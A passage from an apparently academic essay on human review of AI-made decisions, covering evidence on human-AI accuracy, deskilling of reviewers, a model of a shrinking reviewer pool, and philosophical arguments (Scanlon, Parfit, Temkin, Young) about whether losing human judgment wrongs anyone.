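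The results behind this average depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One of the underlying studies used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. Showing people explanations, or the AI's confidence in its answer, made no significant difference on average.

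The experiments vary so much that their averages predict little about any particular office, and the AI systems they tested are several years old. If newer systems outperform people at more tasks, more reviews will fall into the group where human review reduces accuracy. This would support Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine decision. A person may not mind if a reviewer replaces a correct decision with a mistaken one that favours her, but an office that reviewed cases at random would make more mistakes than one that reviewed none.

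These experiments are a better guide to routine supervision, in which an overseer watches a stream of outputs and nobody objects, than to appeals. Most of them gave the person and the AI much the same information. But requests for review are not random, and a complainant can give the reviewer information the model did not have. Marta's loan officer only had to understand that the gap in her employment record was parental leave, not be better than the model at predicting repayment in general. The high reversal rate in Medicare Advantage appeals also shows that reviewers in the field do depart from first decisions.

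A reviewer's independence also depends on when she sees the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that making people think before accepting the AI's suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first, reduced overreliance more than simply showing them explanations. People liked the most effective designs least, but an office could still require reviewers to record an answer before they see the model's, though this would slow reviews.

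In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), published while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, Ben Green examined 41 policies. He argued more broadly that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight then makes flawed systems look legitimate. Green had also run experiments on the problem with Yiling Chen. In one, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, participants decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight would work, before the public approved it.

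Later experiments support Green's criticism where discrimination is concerned. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its own study, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and calls for an integrated system that also checks organisations and outcomes. But Green's criticism weakens the case for system-level oversight duties more than the case for the individual right. Defenders of the right who rely on Article 14 to fill its gaps are relying on the kind of supervision that was weakest in these experiments.

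### A year of approving

Experiments last minutes, but reviewers do the job for years. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say there is almost no systematic study of how repeated delegation to language models affects people's capacity to deliberate. Two workplace studies give some idea of what such research might find.

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed a North American hospital group through its first year of using a system that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. They worked with 42 doctors, physicists, planning specialists and administrators, through 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked. The system succeeded by ordinary measures, as planning took 15% less time and staff felt more confident. Within months, however, some said they approved plans too quickly or accepted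 suggestions they could not explain, and one specialist said, "My intuition is rusting."

Ehsan and colleagues call this "intuition rust" and stress that the hospital's performance figures did not reveal it. The evidence comes from staff self-reports, so we cannot determine from them how much skill staff had lost or whether patients were worse off. The reports do suggest that a manager who watches only speed and quality would learn of a decline late. When staff asked for help, the researchers added a display showing which colleagues had made which earlier choices, when and why. Doctors could then compare their own answers with their colleagues' choices as well as with the machine's answer. Ehsan and colleagues report that the display addressed part of the problem.

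Supervision can also be dull. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months checking an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive, felt cut off from the students, and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. Their doubt was reasonable, since the lecturer used the comments to update the assistant only once. A new interface helped the tutors choose more interesting conversations and share examples with one another, but they remained unsure whether their comments had any effect.

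Eight tutors in one course cannot represent loan officers or judges, whose decisions have higher stakes. But four people supervising software that decides thousands of cases would recognize the tutors' problem. Faas and colleagues borrow a distinction from Baum and Laux between overseers who form their judgments independently and those whose judgments partly consist of what the system shows them. Only people who can still judge independently belong in the reviewer pool, and a bank's staff list does not show which employees can.

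### After the software is switched off

Direct measurements of lost skill come mainly from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors measure their performance by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI, comparing the three months before the centres introduced the software with the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjustment for other factors.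 At those rates, the doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per thousand examinations without AI.

The same review sets out the objections. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so differences between the patients in the two periods, the season or some other trend may have affected the results. It also covered only one country and a short time. Three months seems quick for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have grown used to the software drawing their eye and looked less carefully without it, in which case they might soon recover. The study is at least a warning about habits of attention, but it cannot show what ten years of assistance would do.

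Patients may also benefit. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that many randomised trials have found that detection is higher while the software is on, although doctors also remove more harmless growths and nobody has yet shown that fewer patients die of cancer. A hospital that always used the software would detect more, but its doctors would lose their skill at screening without it. That loss would matter when the software failed and whenever someone had to judge whether it was working.

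Beginners may respond differently from experts. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with detection software did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained without it. The study used existing records and compared only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the result. Still, software that points out growths could plausibly teach trainees what growths look like.

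Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, suggests the opposite for software that supplies the whole answer. The researchers randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant, then tested everyone without it. The group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group finished slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things learned far more than those who let it write the code.

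The trial tested programming rather than the assessment of benefit claims, and one short task with an immediate quiz reveals little about learning over a career. But unlike the Polish study, it used random assignment, and it found that people have to keep doing the thinking themselves to learn while using AI. An office that measures trainees by the number of files they clear gives them a reason to leave the thinking to the AI.

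### Fewer beginners

Trainees can learn on the job only if an institution hires them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tracked employment by age and occupation using records from the largest American payroll company. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks rather than assist with them.

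Lichtinger and Hosseini's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) is closer to the concern about reviewers. It found that junior employment at American firms that adopted generative AI fell relative to other firms, mainly because the adopters hired fewer junior staff rather than dismissing more. The benefits office in the imagined country shrank in the same way.

Other causes could explain much of this. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology firms had overhired during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly addressed this objection by comparing workers within the same firm and checking that the pattern remained without technology companies. But young workers usually suffer first when firms become cautious, and the occupations most exposed to AI may also be those most exposed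 to a downturn. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours.

None of these studies measures how many people can judge a benefit claim or a loan application unaided. But they make it plausible that employers take on fewer beginners when software can do beginners' work, which is reason enough to consider what would follow if they did.

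### The pool over twenty years

Next year's reviewer pool is this year's pool minus those who leave plus those who qualify. Suppose a field has 1,000 competent reviewers and 5% leave each year. If 50 people qualify each year, the pool stays at 1,000. If the field cuts its intake to 10 a year, the pool falls to about 680 after ten years and 490 after twenty.

If *R* is the current pool, *l* the fraction who leave each year and *n* the number who qualify each year, next year's pool is *R*(1 − *l*) + *n*. The pool stops changing size when as many people qualify as leave, at *n*/*l*, which here is 10/0.05, or 200 people. The last column of the table adds the assumption that each year another 3% of the pool stay in their jobs but lose the ability to judge without the machine.

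| Year | 50 qualify each year | 10 qualify each year | 10 qualify, and 3% a year lose the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 679 | 505 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 487 | 290 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 372 | 197 |
| Long run | 1,000 | 200 | 125 |

The numbers are invented, but the shape of the decline does not depend on them. The decline is slow, so no single year looks like a crisis. After twenty years, the pool has 487 reviewers, nearly three-quarters of whom were there at the start, so a visitor would find an experienced and apparently healthy profession. The model understates the decline in later years, because an ageing workforce retires faster than the 5% a year it assumes.

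Recovery would also be slow. If the field then went back to 50 newly qualified people a year, it would have about 820 reviewers after another twenty years. Doubling the old intake to 100 would restore the pool in about eight years, provided enough experienced people remained to teach the newcomers and the office still had ordinary cases for them to practise on.

A right to human review would give little warning of any of this. In the earlier benefits example, about 90 reviewers could handle every contested claim. If the profession shrank by four-fifths, to 200 reviewers, the office would still have more than twice as many as it needed to honour every request for review promptly and competently.

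### Deliberate practice

People can keep a skill even when a machine usually does the work. Airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising an autopilot but must still be able to fly the aircraft. American rules require them to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In 2013, after finding an increase in manual handling errors, the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed.

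In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away various kinds of automation to test how well they had kept their flying skills. Their control of the aircraft was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew did better.

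This supports the reply but also narrows it. With only occasional practice, manual skills held up better than judgment, which is what a reviewer contributes. A benefits office that copied the airlines would have to do more than have reviewers sign off files. It could have each reviewer spend one day in five deciding ordinary claims without seeing the model's answer. For 90 reviewers, that would cost the equivalent of 18 salaries and, at 2,000 claims a year for a full-time caseworker, produce 36,000 unaided decisions a year. That expense is trivial for an office that handles 10 million claims, so the loss of skill is hardly inevitable.

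However, aviation has oversight that most offices lack. A crash is public, investigators look for its cause, and a regulator can ground an airline. When caseworkers forget how a rule can produce wrong decisions, nobody investigates. Pilots practise because a regulator and their employers require it, and a passenger's right to compensation for a delayed flight would not have made them do so.

Some skills can be lost without harm. Engineers do not miss the slide rule, and a benefits office can rely on calculators even if nobody there can still add up a claim by hand. But people can misjudge which skills they will need. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed to have replaced it, and brought it back in 2015 because an enemy might disable the satellites. A society can safely give up a skill if nobody needs it to notice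 that the machine is wrong, to replace the machine, or to decide whether its rules are good. By that test, a benefits office can give up arithmetic by hand but not the knowledge of how seasonal work affects a family's income. Writers on "moral deskilling" would add that people also need to keep practicing how to weigh other people's claims.

### Why the right obliges no one to train

A right to human review creates a duty to the person who holds it. If Marta has this right, her bank owes her a competent reviewer for her application. The bank fulfils that duty when one of its four remaining loan officers reads her file. She cannot complain that it has hired no trainees, since that takes nothing from her. It might harm borrowers twenty years from now, but they have not applied for anything yet. If nobody competent is left when they do apply, a court can declare that the bank has violated their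 right, but it cannot supply the experience that a reviewer would have needed ten years to acquire. Article 26 of the AI Act does not solve this problem, because its competence requirement covers only the system in use now.

Individual rights do sometimes force institutions to maintain capacity. The European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a court hearing within a reasonable time. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that states must organise their legal systems so that courts can meet that requirement, and that a chronic backlog does not excuse delay. A court could apply the same reasoning to human review and order an office to keep enough qualified people to hear complaints promptly.

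Under such a ruling, the right would oblige institutions to train some people, but, like the ruling on reviewers' practice imagined earlier, it would protect only as many people as the contested cases required. An institution with 90 reviewers, 5% of whom leave each year, would have to train four or five people a year. The right would not require it to train the other 45 people a year who once kept the pool at 1,000.

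## Whether the loss wrongs anyone

Marta's bank owes her a competent reviewer. She cannot complain about the trainees it never hired, but perhaps someone else can. If banks and benefits offices owe it to particular people to keep humans making decisions, the law could give those people a right to insist on it. Otherwise, the loss may still be bad, but it is unclear whose right could prevent it.

### Harming, wronging and making the world worse

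On one prominent account, an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* contrasts this comparative account with a causal one, on which an event harms someone by causing her to be in a bad state.

Wronging someone is different from harming them. *In Defense of Directed Duties* (Jonker 2017) gives the example of a promise to help Stephanie move house. Someone who breaks the promise does wrong, and he also wrongs Stephanie, because he owed her the help. A duty that one person owes to another is a directed duty. If Stephanie's brother turns up with a van and she moves faster than she would have with the promised help, the broken promise has wronged her without harming her. A café owner who loses her customers to a better café is harmed but not wronged.

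An outcome might also be worse even if it harms or wrongs nobody, for instance if a beetle species that no one would ever have noticed dies out. Philosophers disagree about whether such impersonal bads exist.

Directed duties matter for law because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person has a claim to something exactly when someone owes her a duty to provide it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a duty owed to her. On one view, she must have an interest important enough to ground the duty. Margaret Gilbert, in *Rights and Demands: A Response to Kamm* (2025), equates a duty to someone with that person's standing to demand the action. Under a test from Allen Buchanan's *The Heart of Human Rights*, quoted in *18 Moral Duties are Subject-Grounded* (2020), a person has a right only if something about her is enough to explain why an office owes the duty to her. Showing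 that the office has a duty, even one regarding her, does not show that she has a right.

A duty to keep humans judging has two obvious candidates for this role, people alive now and people not yet born.

### What living people could complain of

In the imagined country, a citizen could once expect people like her to decide whether she got a benefit or went to prison, and that she might one day decide such things about them. She had standing as a judge among others, even if she never worked in an office or a court, much as a voter who stays at home still has a vote. She loses that standing once machines decide everything. She could reasonably mind the loss even if every decision were right, as an adult might mind having an excellent trustee manage all her money.

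Many people agreed to the change, and most gained from it, but their agreement proves little because they agreed to single decisions, as Kahn's rail travellers did, and not to their combined effect. A claimant also cannot waive her neighbour's complaint by waiving her own.

A bigger obstacle is that the citizen who loses her standing also gets her money sooner and her scan read in time. If she is better off on balance, delegation has not harmed her on the comparative account. It could still have wronged her, as the broken promise wronged Stephanie, but nobody promised the citizen that humans would keep reading files.

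A caseworker who loses a job she loves has a stronger complaint, but it is about her livelihood and vocation. If the office waits for its staff to retire before handing their work to AI, nobody has even that complaint.

### Small complaints under contractualism

Contractualism offers a test of whether a small loss to everyone wrongs anyone. Scanlon (2025) restates and partly revises this moral theory in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*. On this theory, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Her reason must be personal, based on how living under the principle would affect her, and she must take other people's reasons into account.

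A principle might let offices delegate any type of decision that a machine makes better. A citizen objects that she would lose her standing as a judge among others. A claimant replies that without delegation she would wait six months for money she needs for rent. In his earlier work, Scanlon weighed an objection only against the single strongest reason on the other side. By that test, the claimant's reason easily outweighs the citizen's objection. The result is the same whether one citizen objects or 40 million do, because each objection is weighed separately.

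He had a good reason for this restriction. In his Transmitter Room case, a technician is getting painful electric shocks, and the only way to free him is to interrupt the broadcast of a football match that millions are watching. If the viewers' small disappointments could be added together, enough of them would justify leaving him there.

Scanlon now thinks the restriction was a mistake, because it leaves out the reasons of most of the people affected. Suppose a rescuer can save four strangers on one rock or three on another, and one of the four objects to a principle that would let the rescuer save the three. She has to consider the reasons of everyone on the other rock, and together these count against her objecting. Her three companions' reasons do not strengthen her objection, because they are not hers. But if the rescuer saves her, her companions will live too, which offsets the three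 deaths on the other rock. No reason then remains to set against her own wish to live, so she can reasonably reject the principle.

As a result, reasons against rejecting a principle add up but reasons for rejecting it do not. Forty million small losses of standing therefore never become one large complaint. These losses might still offset the claimants' reasons, as the companions' lives offset the three deaths, and so leave each citizen's small objection in force. The revised theory seems to allow this, although Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones.

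Some arithmetic shows how much would depend on such an account. In an earlier example, delegation prevented 300,000 wrongful refusals a year. For the losses of 40 million citizens to offset that, each loss would have to be about 1/133 as serious as a wrongful refusal. If a wrongful refusal is as bad as losing €4,000, each citizen would have to mind her lost standing as much as losing €30 a year. Some people surely would, but others would mind it less.

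Scanlon adds that a reason counts only if it is relevant to the decision, and that relevance depends on how the people involved are related as well as on how much is at stake. The viewers' enjoyment is relevant to when the company schedules routine maintenance, but not to whether the technician should go on suffering. Likewise, a citizen's interest in human judgment seems irrelevant to whether a claimant should wait six months for rent money, but it may well be relevant to whether the office, once it has paid her promptly, should employ a few people to decide ordinary claims without the machine.

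Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, have less trouble adding up small harms to different people. Norcross's *Comparing Harms* discusses a vast number of people whose headaches will last another hour unless an innocent person dies. Anyone who thinks that enough headaches could outweigh a death can say the same about small losses of standing. But no one suffers the total, so this would show only that delegation made the outcome worse, not that it wronged anyone.

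### Effects within one life

Small effects on the same person add up, even for a contractualist. Scanlon borrows Parfit's example of polluters who each shorten other people's lives by less than a minute. If a million such acts each shorten a woman's life by half a minute, she loses almost a year and has a serious personal reason to reject a principle that permits them. A citizen could likewise add up what she loses when her benefits office, bank, hospital, employer and courts all delegate their decisions.

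But her gains from those same institutions also add up, so unlike the polluters' victim, she may come out ahead. To show that she is wronged, she needs to identify a loss that the gains do not make up for. The best candidate is the loss of what Mill called security. Scanlon holds that people have reason to want assurance that certain things will not happen to them, beyond their reason to avoid each one. A citizen could want assurance that somebody would still know how to do the work if the machines went wrong or voters wanted different rules. Every citizen has a substantial personal reason to want this.

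This is the most plausible way delegation might wrong living people. It supports a duty to maintain a pool of competent reviewers, but not a duty to keep humans judging most cases, because citizens can have the assurance even if humans judge few of them. A group of 90 well-practised reviewers and a training programme might satisfy the duty to maintain the pool.

It is also unclear which office would be committing the wrong. Where many small acts cause a problem and no shared rule exists to prevent it, Scanlon thinks people go wrong mainly by not helping to establish one. A benefits office that kept five caseworkers on ordinary files would have done little if it told no one, but it would have done its part if it published the practice and pressed for a national standard. He compares this to Kant's imperfect duties, which require people to take some steps but do not specify which, so no claimant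 could go to court and demand a particular step.

### People who would otherwise never exist

Parfit's non-identity problem makes it hard to say that delegation harms future people, even though they seem to have more to lose, since they inherit a country in which nobody can judge.

Suppose the country chooses in 2030 between two policies, Delegate and Keep. Under Delegate, one couple receives a housing benefit in a day and moves in together in the spring, while under Keep they wait until autumn. A child they conceive months later grows from a different egg and sperm and is a different child. Delegate also leads thousands of people who would have become caseworkers to take other jobs and meet other partners. These differences spread through each generation until hardly anyone alive under one policy would have existed under the other.

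Lena is born in 2110 under Delegate. She has a good life in a well-run country where no human has judged a benefit claim for decades. If she complains that her great-grandparents should have chosen Keep, they could reply that she would never have been born if they had. Delegate did not make her worse off, and the same is true of everyone she knows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the puzzle partly to the intuition that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. In one of Parfit's cases, a community depletes its resources instead of conserving them. Most people think this is wrong even if it is worse for no one who ever lives. Delegate is easier to defend than depletion, because Lena may be as well off as the people who would have lived under Keep.

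Lena could appeal to the causal account of harm, which does not compare her life with an alternative. She would then have to show that living without human judges is a bad state, which is what is in dispute in a well-governed country. She could instead say that the policy violated a right of hers without harming her. This is an odd right, because respecting it would have required that she never exist.

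Contractualists have a better reply. Scanlon asks whether someone in a certain position could reject a principle, so the objection might belong to whoever is living in 2110. This avoids the problem of identity, but the complaint is then hardly Lena's own. Contractualists also still need a reason strong enough to reject the principle, and security is again the most likely one.

Some decisions do not change who is born. Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, describes a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills or injures thousands. Plausibly, the same people would have been born if he had checked it, so he harms them in the ordinary way. An official who deletes the only manual for deciding claims by hand might resemble this technician, if nobody notices until the software fails. Future people could have a complaint against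 such neglect even if they have none against the policy that made the manual important.

### Two worlds with equal welfare

Even if delegation harms and wrongs nobody, it might still be an impersonal bad. Comparing two imaginary worlds isolates this possibility. In the judging world, people decide benefit claims, loans, diagnoses and sentences, and they make mistakes. In the governed world, machines make all these decisions well, they never fail, and nobody misuses them. The same people live in both worlds, and each person is equally well off in both, perhaps because better weather in the judging world makes up for its mistakes. Is the governed world worse in any way?

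Many people would feel that the loss is bad even if it is worse for no one. But a common principle holds that one outcome cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin calls this principle the Slogan and argues that it is false.

Temkin's main example compares two afterlives. In one, saints fare better than sinners, as they deserve. In the other, sinners fare better than saints, although nobody is worse off than in the first. According to the Slogan, the second afterlife cannot be worse in any respect. Temkin thinks most people would disagree, because there is something bad about the worst murderers faring better than the kindest saints.

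The economist and philosopher John Broome replies that the change is bad for the saints, because suffering an injustice is bad for a person. Temkin answers that the saints may live in a separate heaven and never hear of the sinners, or may be saintly enough to be glad for them. He also imagines a world containing only sinners, who live in bliss. The injustice would then have to be bad for the sinners themselves, which is implausible. Broome does not accept this last case, because he thinks justice requires only that sinners do worse than saints, so a world without saints involves no such injustice.

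The two worlds can be equal if only conscious experience makes a life go well. If getting what one wants also counts, the governed world is worse for people who deeply want humans to judge, unless something compensates them. Temkin makes this point against Robert Nozick, who implies that nobody else can complain if a million fans each freely pay the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain 25 cents and he ends up rich. In that case, Temkin argues, people deeply committed to equality are worse off by the standard of their own desires. Cumulative delegation also proceeds by free choices, and it leaves some people living in a country they deeply did not want.

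A third theory holds that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Judging well and taking responsibility for the result could be among these things, in which case delegation would deprive particular people of something good. Temkin points out that anyone can defend the Slogan by adding to the list of what is good for people, but the Slogan then no longer rules anything out.

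*Welfare and Outcome* (2002), a critical reply to Temkin, fairly objects that part of his case goes over old and inconclusive debates about whether mental states are all that matter. His examples also concern desert and equality, so if they succeed, they show that an impersonal bad is possible, not that the loss of human judgment is one. Temkin also insists that ideals compete. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, because it is unfair, but he would not blind anyone to make it fairer. Similarly, someone could regret the governed world and still refuse to let a single claimant go hungry to avoid it.

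### Practices that outlast the people in them

Samuel Scheffler (2018) offers a different account of what people might be attached to in the judging world. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, he argues that some of our strongest reasons to care about the future come from what we already value and our disposition to preserve it, not from a duty to promote the good. The New Statesman (2020) lists philosophy, literature, sport and religion among activities that give life meaning partly because they belong to an enterprise spanning generations. Judging in court plausibly belongs on this list. A judge works with decisions made centuries ago and adds her own for others to use, and she would probably care if she learned that her generation would be the last to do so.

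This gives people living now a reason to resist delegation even if no one would be worse off. But it doesn't show that the governed world is worse. People who had always lived there might have no attachment to human judging, and so would not have this reason to want it. The reason also varies with the kind of work, since many people value the tradition of judging in court but few feel that way about checking income thresholds.

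Scheffler argues more broadly that much of what people value depends on their assuming that humanity will survive them. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, doubts that this assumption is as closely tied to conservatism as Scheffler supposes. If Cholbi is right, a person could want humanity to continue without wanting it to continue judging. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* mentions that Scheffler imagines caregiver robots and does not think they would suffice. But the world governed by AI still has people who can write novels and play football.

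### Whether the intuition tracks hidden risks

A welfarist, who judges outcomes only by how well lives go, can explain the intuition about the two worlds without accepting it. In every society we know of, people who could not check their rulers were in danger. Even when told that the machines in the governed world never fail, we may not be able to believe it, so our unease is really about what might happen to the people there.

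We can remove the risk by supposing that both worlds have ended and the machines never failed. If the governed world still seems to have missed something, fear for its inhabitants can't justify that judgment. The welfarist can reply that feelings formed in a dangerous world persist even when a thought experiment removes the danger. This is plausible, but it would also discredit the judgment about saints and sinners, since rewarding murderers is dangerous in practice too. A consistent welfarist would accept that. The two-worlds case therefore gives only modest support to the idea of an impersonal bad, and it will mainly persuade people who already trust such judgments.

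The dispute makes only a limited difference in practice. Machines fail and governments change, so the welfarist also has reason to keep people who can judge. Her only disagreement with someone who sees the loss as an impersonal bad is about how much human judging a society should keep once it has dealt with those risks.

### What follows for the law

An impersonal bad can justify a public duty. Legislatures protect rare beetles and old buildings without first identifying anyone whom their loss would wrong. Similarly, the German rule that officials must examine some tax returns at random requires human judgment, but no taxpayer can demand that the office pick her return.

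An individual moral right must belong to someone, so a loss that is bad without being bad for anyone does not give anyone such a right. The philosopher Joseph Raz defends a possible exception, a right that people hold together because of an interest they share.

A legislature could still use individual legal rights for this purpose. *18 Moral Duties are Subject-Grounded* quotes another passage in which Buchanan observes that the legal right to due process imposes far more demanding duties than one person's moral claim could justify. A legal right can serve people other than its holder. A legislature could therefore give anyone whose claim is refused the right to a reviewer who regularly decides claims without the machine, partly for everyone else's benefit.

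Such a right would still fit the loss poorly, because its holder can waive it for her own reasons. If Marta trades her right to review for a lower interest rate, she gives up a protection meant to serve other people too. An individual cannot waive a public duty in this way, but the duty depends on an authority willing to enforce it.

The loss may be of more than one kind, and a mixed view seems the most defensible. Scanlon accepts that morality extends beyond what people owe to each other. He gives the example of animal suffering, which matters without violating a duty that rational beings owe one another. He also describes Véronique Munoz-Dardé's hybrid view, on which a rescuer who saves the smaller of two groups of strangers wrongs no one but still ought to have saved the larger group, because that would have done more good.

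On a mixed view, some reasons to limit delegation are duties to particular people and others are not. The office owes each claimant a competent review, and public institutions probably owe living citizens the assurance that somebody could take over from the machines. Any further reason to keep people judging, such as the value of continuing an old practice, is not a duty the office owes to anyone. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that at least some impersonal and hybrid, or mixed, theories lead to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. That problem arises when a theory adds up welfare across people. Valuing a practice does not require this, so a mixed view of this kind may avoid the problem.

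The grounds should not carry equal weight when they conflict. Suppose an office lacks the resources both to clear its backlog and to have officials decide a sample of ordinary claims. If the sample would only preserve the practice of human decision-making for its own sake, the office should clear the backlog first, because it owes the waiting claimants their money. If the office needs the sample to keep its reviewers competent, the choice is harder, because it owes people that competence too.

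## Structural injustice theory applied to delegation

An office can delegate decisions to AI without wronging anyone in particular. The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that injustice can exist without such a wrong. Her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) sets out a theory of structural injustice, which many people produce together while acting within accepted rules. Cumulative delegation seems to work in a similar way, so the theory might explain what is wrong with it and who should act.

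### Sandy's search for a home

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer has bought her run-down building in the city and plans to turn it into condominiums. She already spends more than three hours a day on buses and wants to live closer to work, but the few apartments near the mall are too expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a small apartment 45 minutes' drive from her job and puts her savings into a down payment on a car. She then learns that the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, which she cannot pay.

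Nobody in this story treats Sandy badly. The letting agent tries hard to help, the deposit is normal practice, and the owner was free to sell. (In the book she also meets some discrimination, as Mathias Risse mentions in his review of *Responsibility for Justice*, but the shortage of affordable homes near her work matters more.) Young still thinks Sandy suffers an injustice, because her trouble has social causes and is predictable, unlike being struck by lightning. Home buyers, lenders, developers and planners together produce the shortage, although many of them regret it.

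Past decisions also limit what people can do now. Planners chose the routes of highways and railways long ago, and Sandy has to search in the city that resulted. Delegation leaves similar constraints. A manager who inherits a benefits office with no trainees and no training course may have little choice but to renew the software contract.

### Where the definition fits

*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) describes structural injustice as the result of many people and institutions pursuing their own goals within given rules and accepted norms. Their combined actions put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and exercise their capacities, while enabling others to dominate or giving them abundant resources.

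Delegation clearly has diffuse causes of this kind, since managers, banks and claimants each pursue ordinary goals and can all keep within the law.

Barry and Ferracioli, in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, doubt that the causes are so diffuse even in Sandy's case. They trace her situation largely to political leaders, who decide how much to invest in social housing and whether investors may keep homes empty. Delegation has identifiable decision-makers too, such as a minister who abolishes the training budget for benefits assessors. But no minister decides how readily borrowers accept an instant answer, so Young's account is right about much of the process.

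It is harder to say who is under threat. Young's words about capacities fit the loss of judgment less well than they seem to. A country that stops training assessors does remove the means of becoming one, but Young meant the capacities people need for a good life as they define it, and few people need to assess benefit claims to live well. Domination seems to fit better. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young described it as institutional conditions that keep people from helping to determine their actions or the conditions of their actions. Citizens who vote for a new benefits policy but can find nobody able to design or run it may be in that position.

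### A loss that everyone shares

The requirement that others gain is the hardest to meet, because if all humans lose the practice of judging, perhaps no one gains.

In two hypothetical countries, humans judge 2% of loan applications. In the first, a public agency owns the lending model, which is used for ministers and cleaners alike, and officials pick the 2% at random. In the second, three companies own the models, and the 2% come from wealthy customers of private banks, who can talk to a lender who knows them. Everyone else has to accept the model's decision and can lose a home or a business if refused. The first country probably does not fit Young's definition, but the second does, because the owners and the private customers gain from an arrangement that puts other people at risk.

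If the second country copies the first, it removes an injustice, but humans judge no more applications than before and the reviewer pool is no larger. Young's theory therefore gives a government reason to correct the unequal parts of delegation, but it could do so without restoring any human judgment.

A defender could argue that a loss shared by everyone counts as a structural injustice under the looser wording of Young's 2003 lecture. There, Young describes structural injustices as harms that result from processes in which many people take part, and says only that they "usually" create privileged people as well as victims. But Young also says that all social structures constrain people, and that injustice arises when the way they do so, and the opportunities they leave people, make the terms of cooperation unfair. A burden that falls on everyone alike, in return for benefits that everyone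 receives, is hard to call unfair, even if it is an impersonal bad.

*What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown, 2024) summarises Jonathan Wolff's distinction between structural harm and structural injustice. A structural harm is merely an unfortunate result of social processes. Calling it an injustice requires a social structure, something that keeps the structure in place, a significant harm or risk to a group, and an identifiable reason to think the harm unjust. A loss of judgment that everyone shares may be a structural harm for which nobody can give such a reason.

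In practice, the first country would have trouble staying equal. Some people must set the model's aims and decide when to replace it, and they become harder to challenge as fewer outsiders understand lending. Young's definition requires only a threat of domination, so it could apply before anyone abuses this position. This is the best argument for bringing a general loss of judgment under the theory, though on this argument the loss is wrong because it gives a few people power over the rest.

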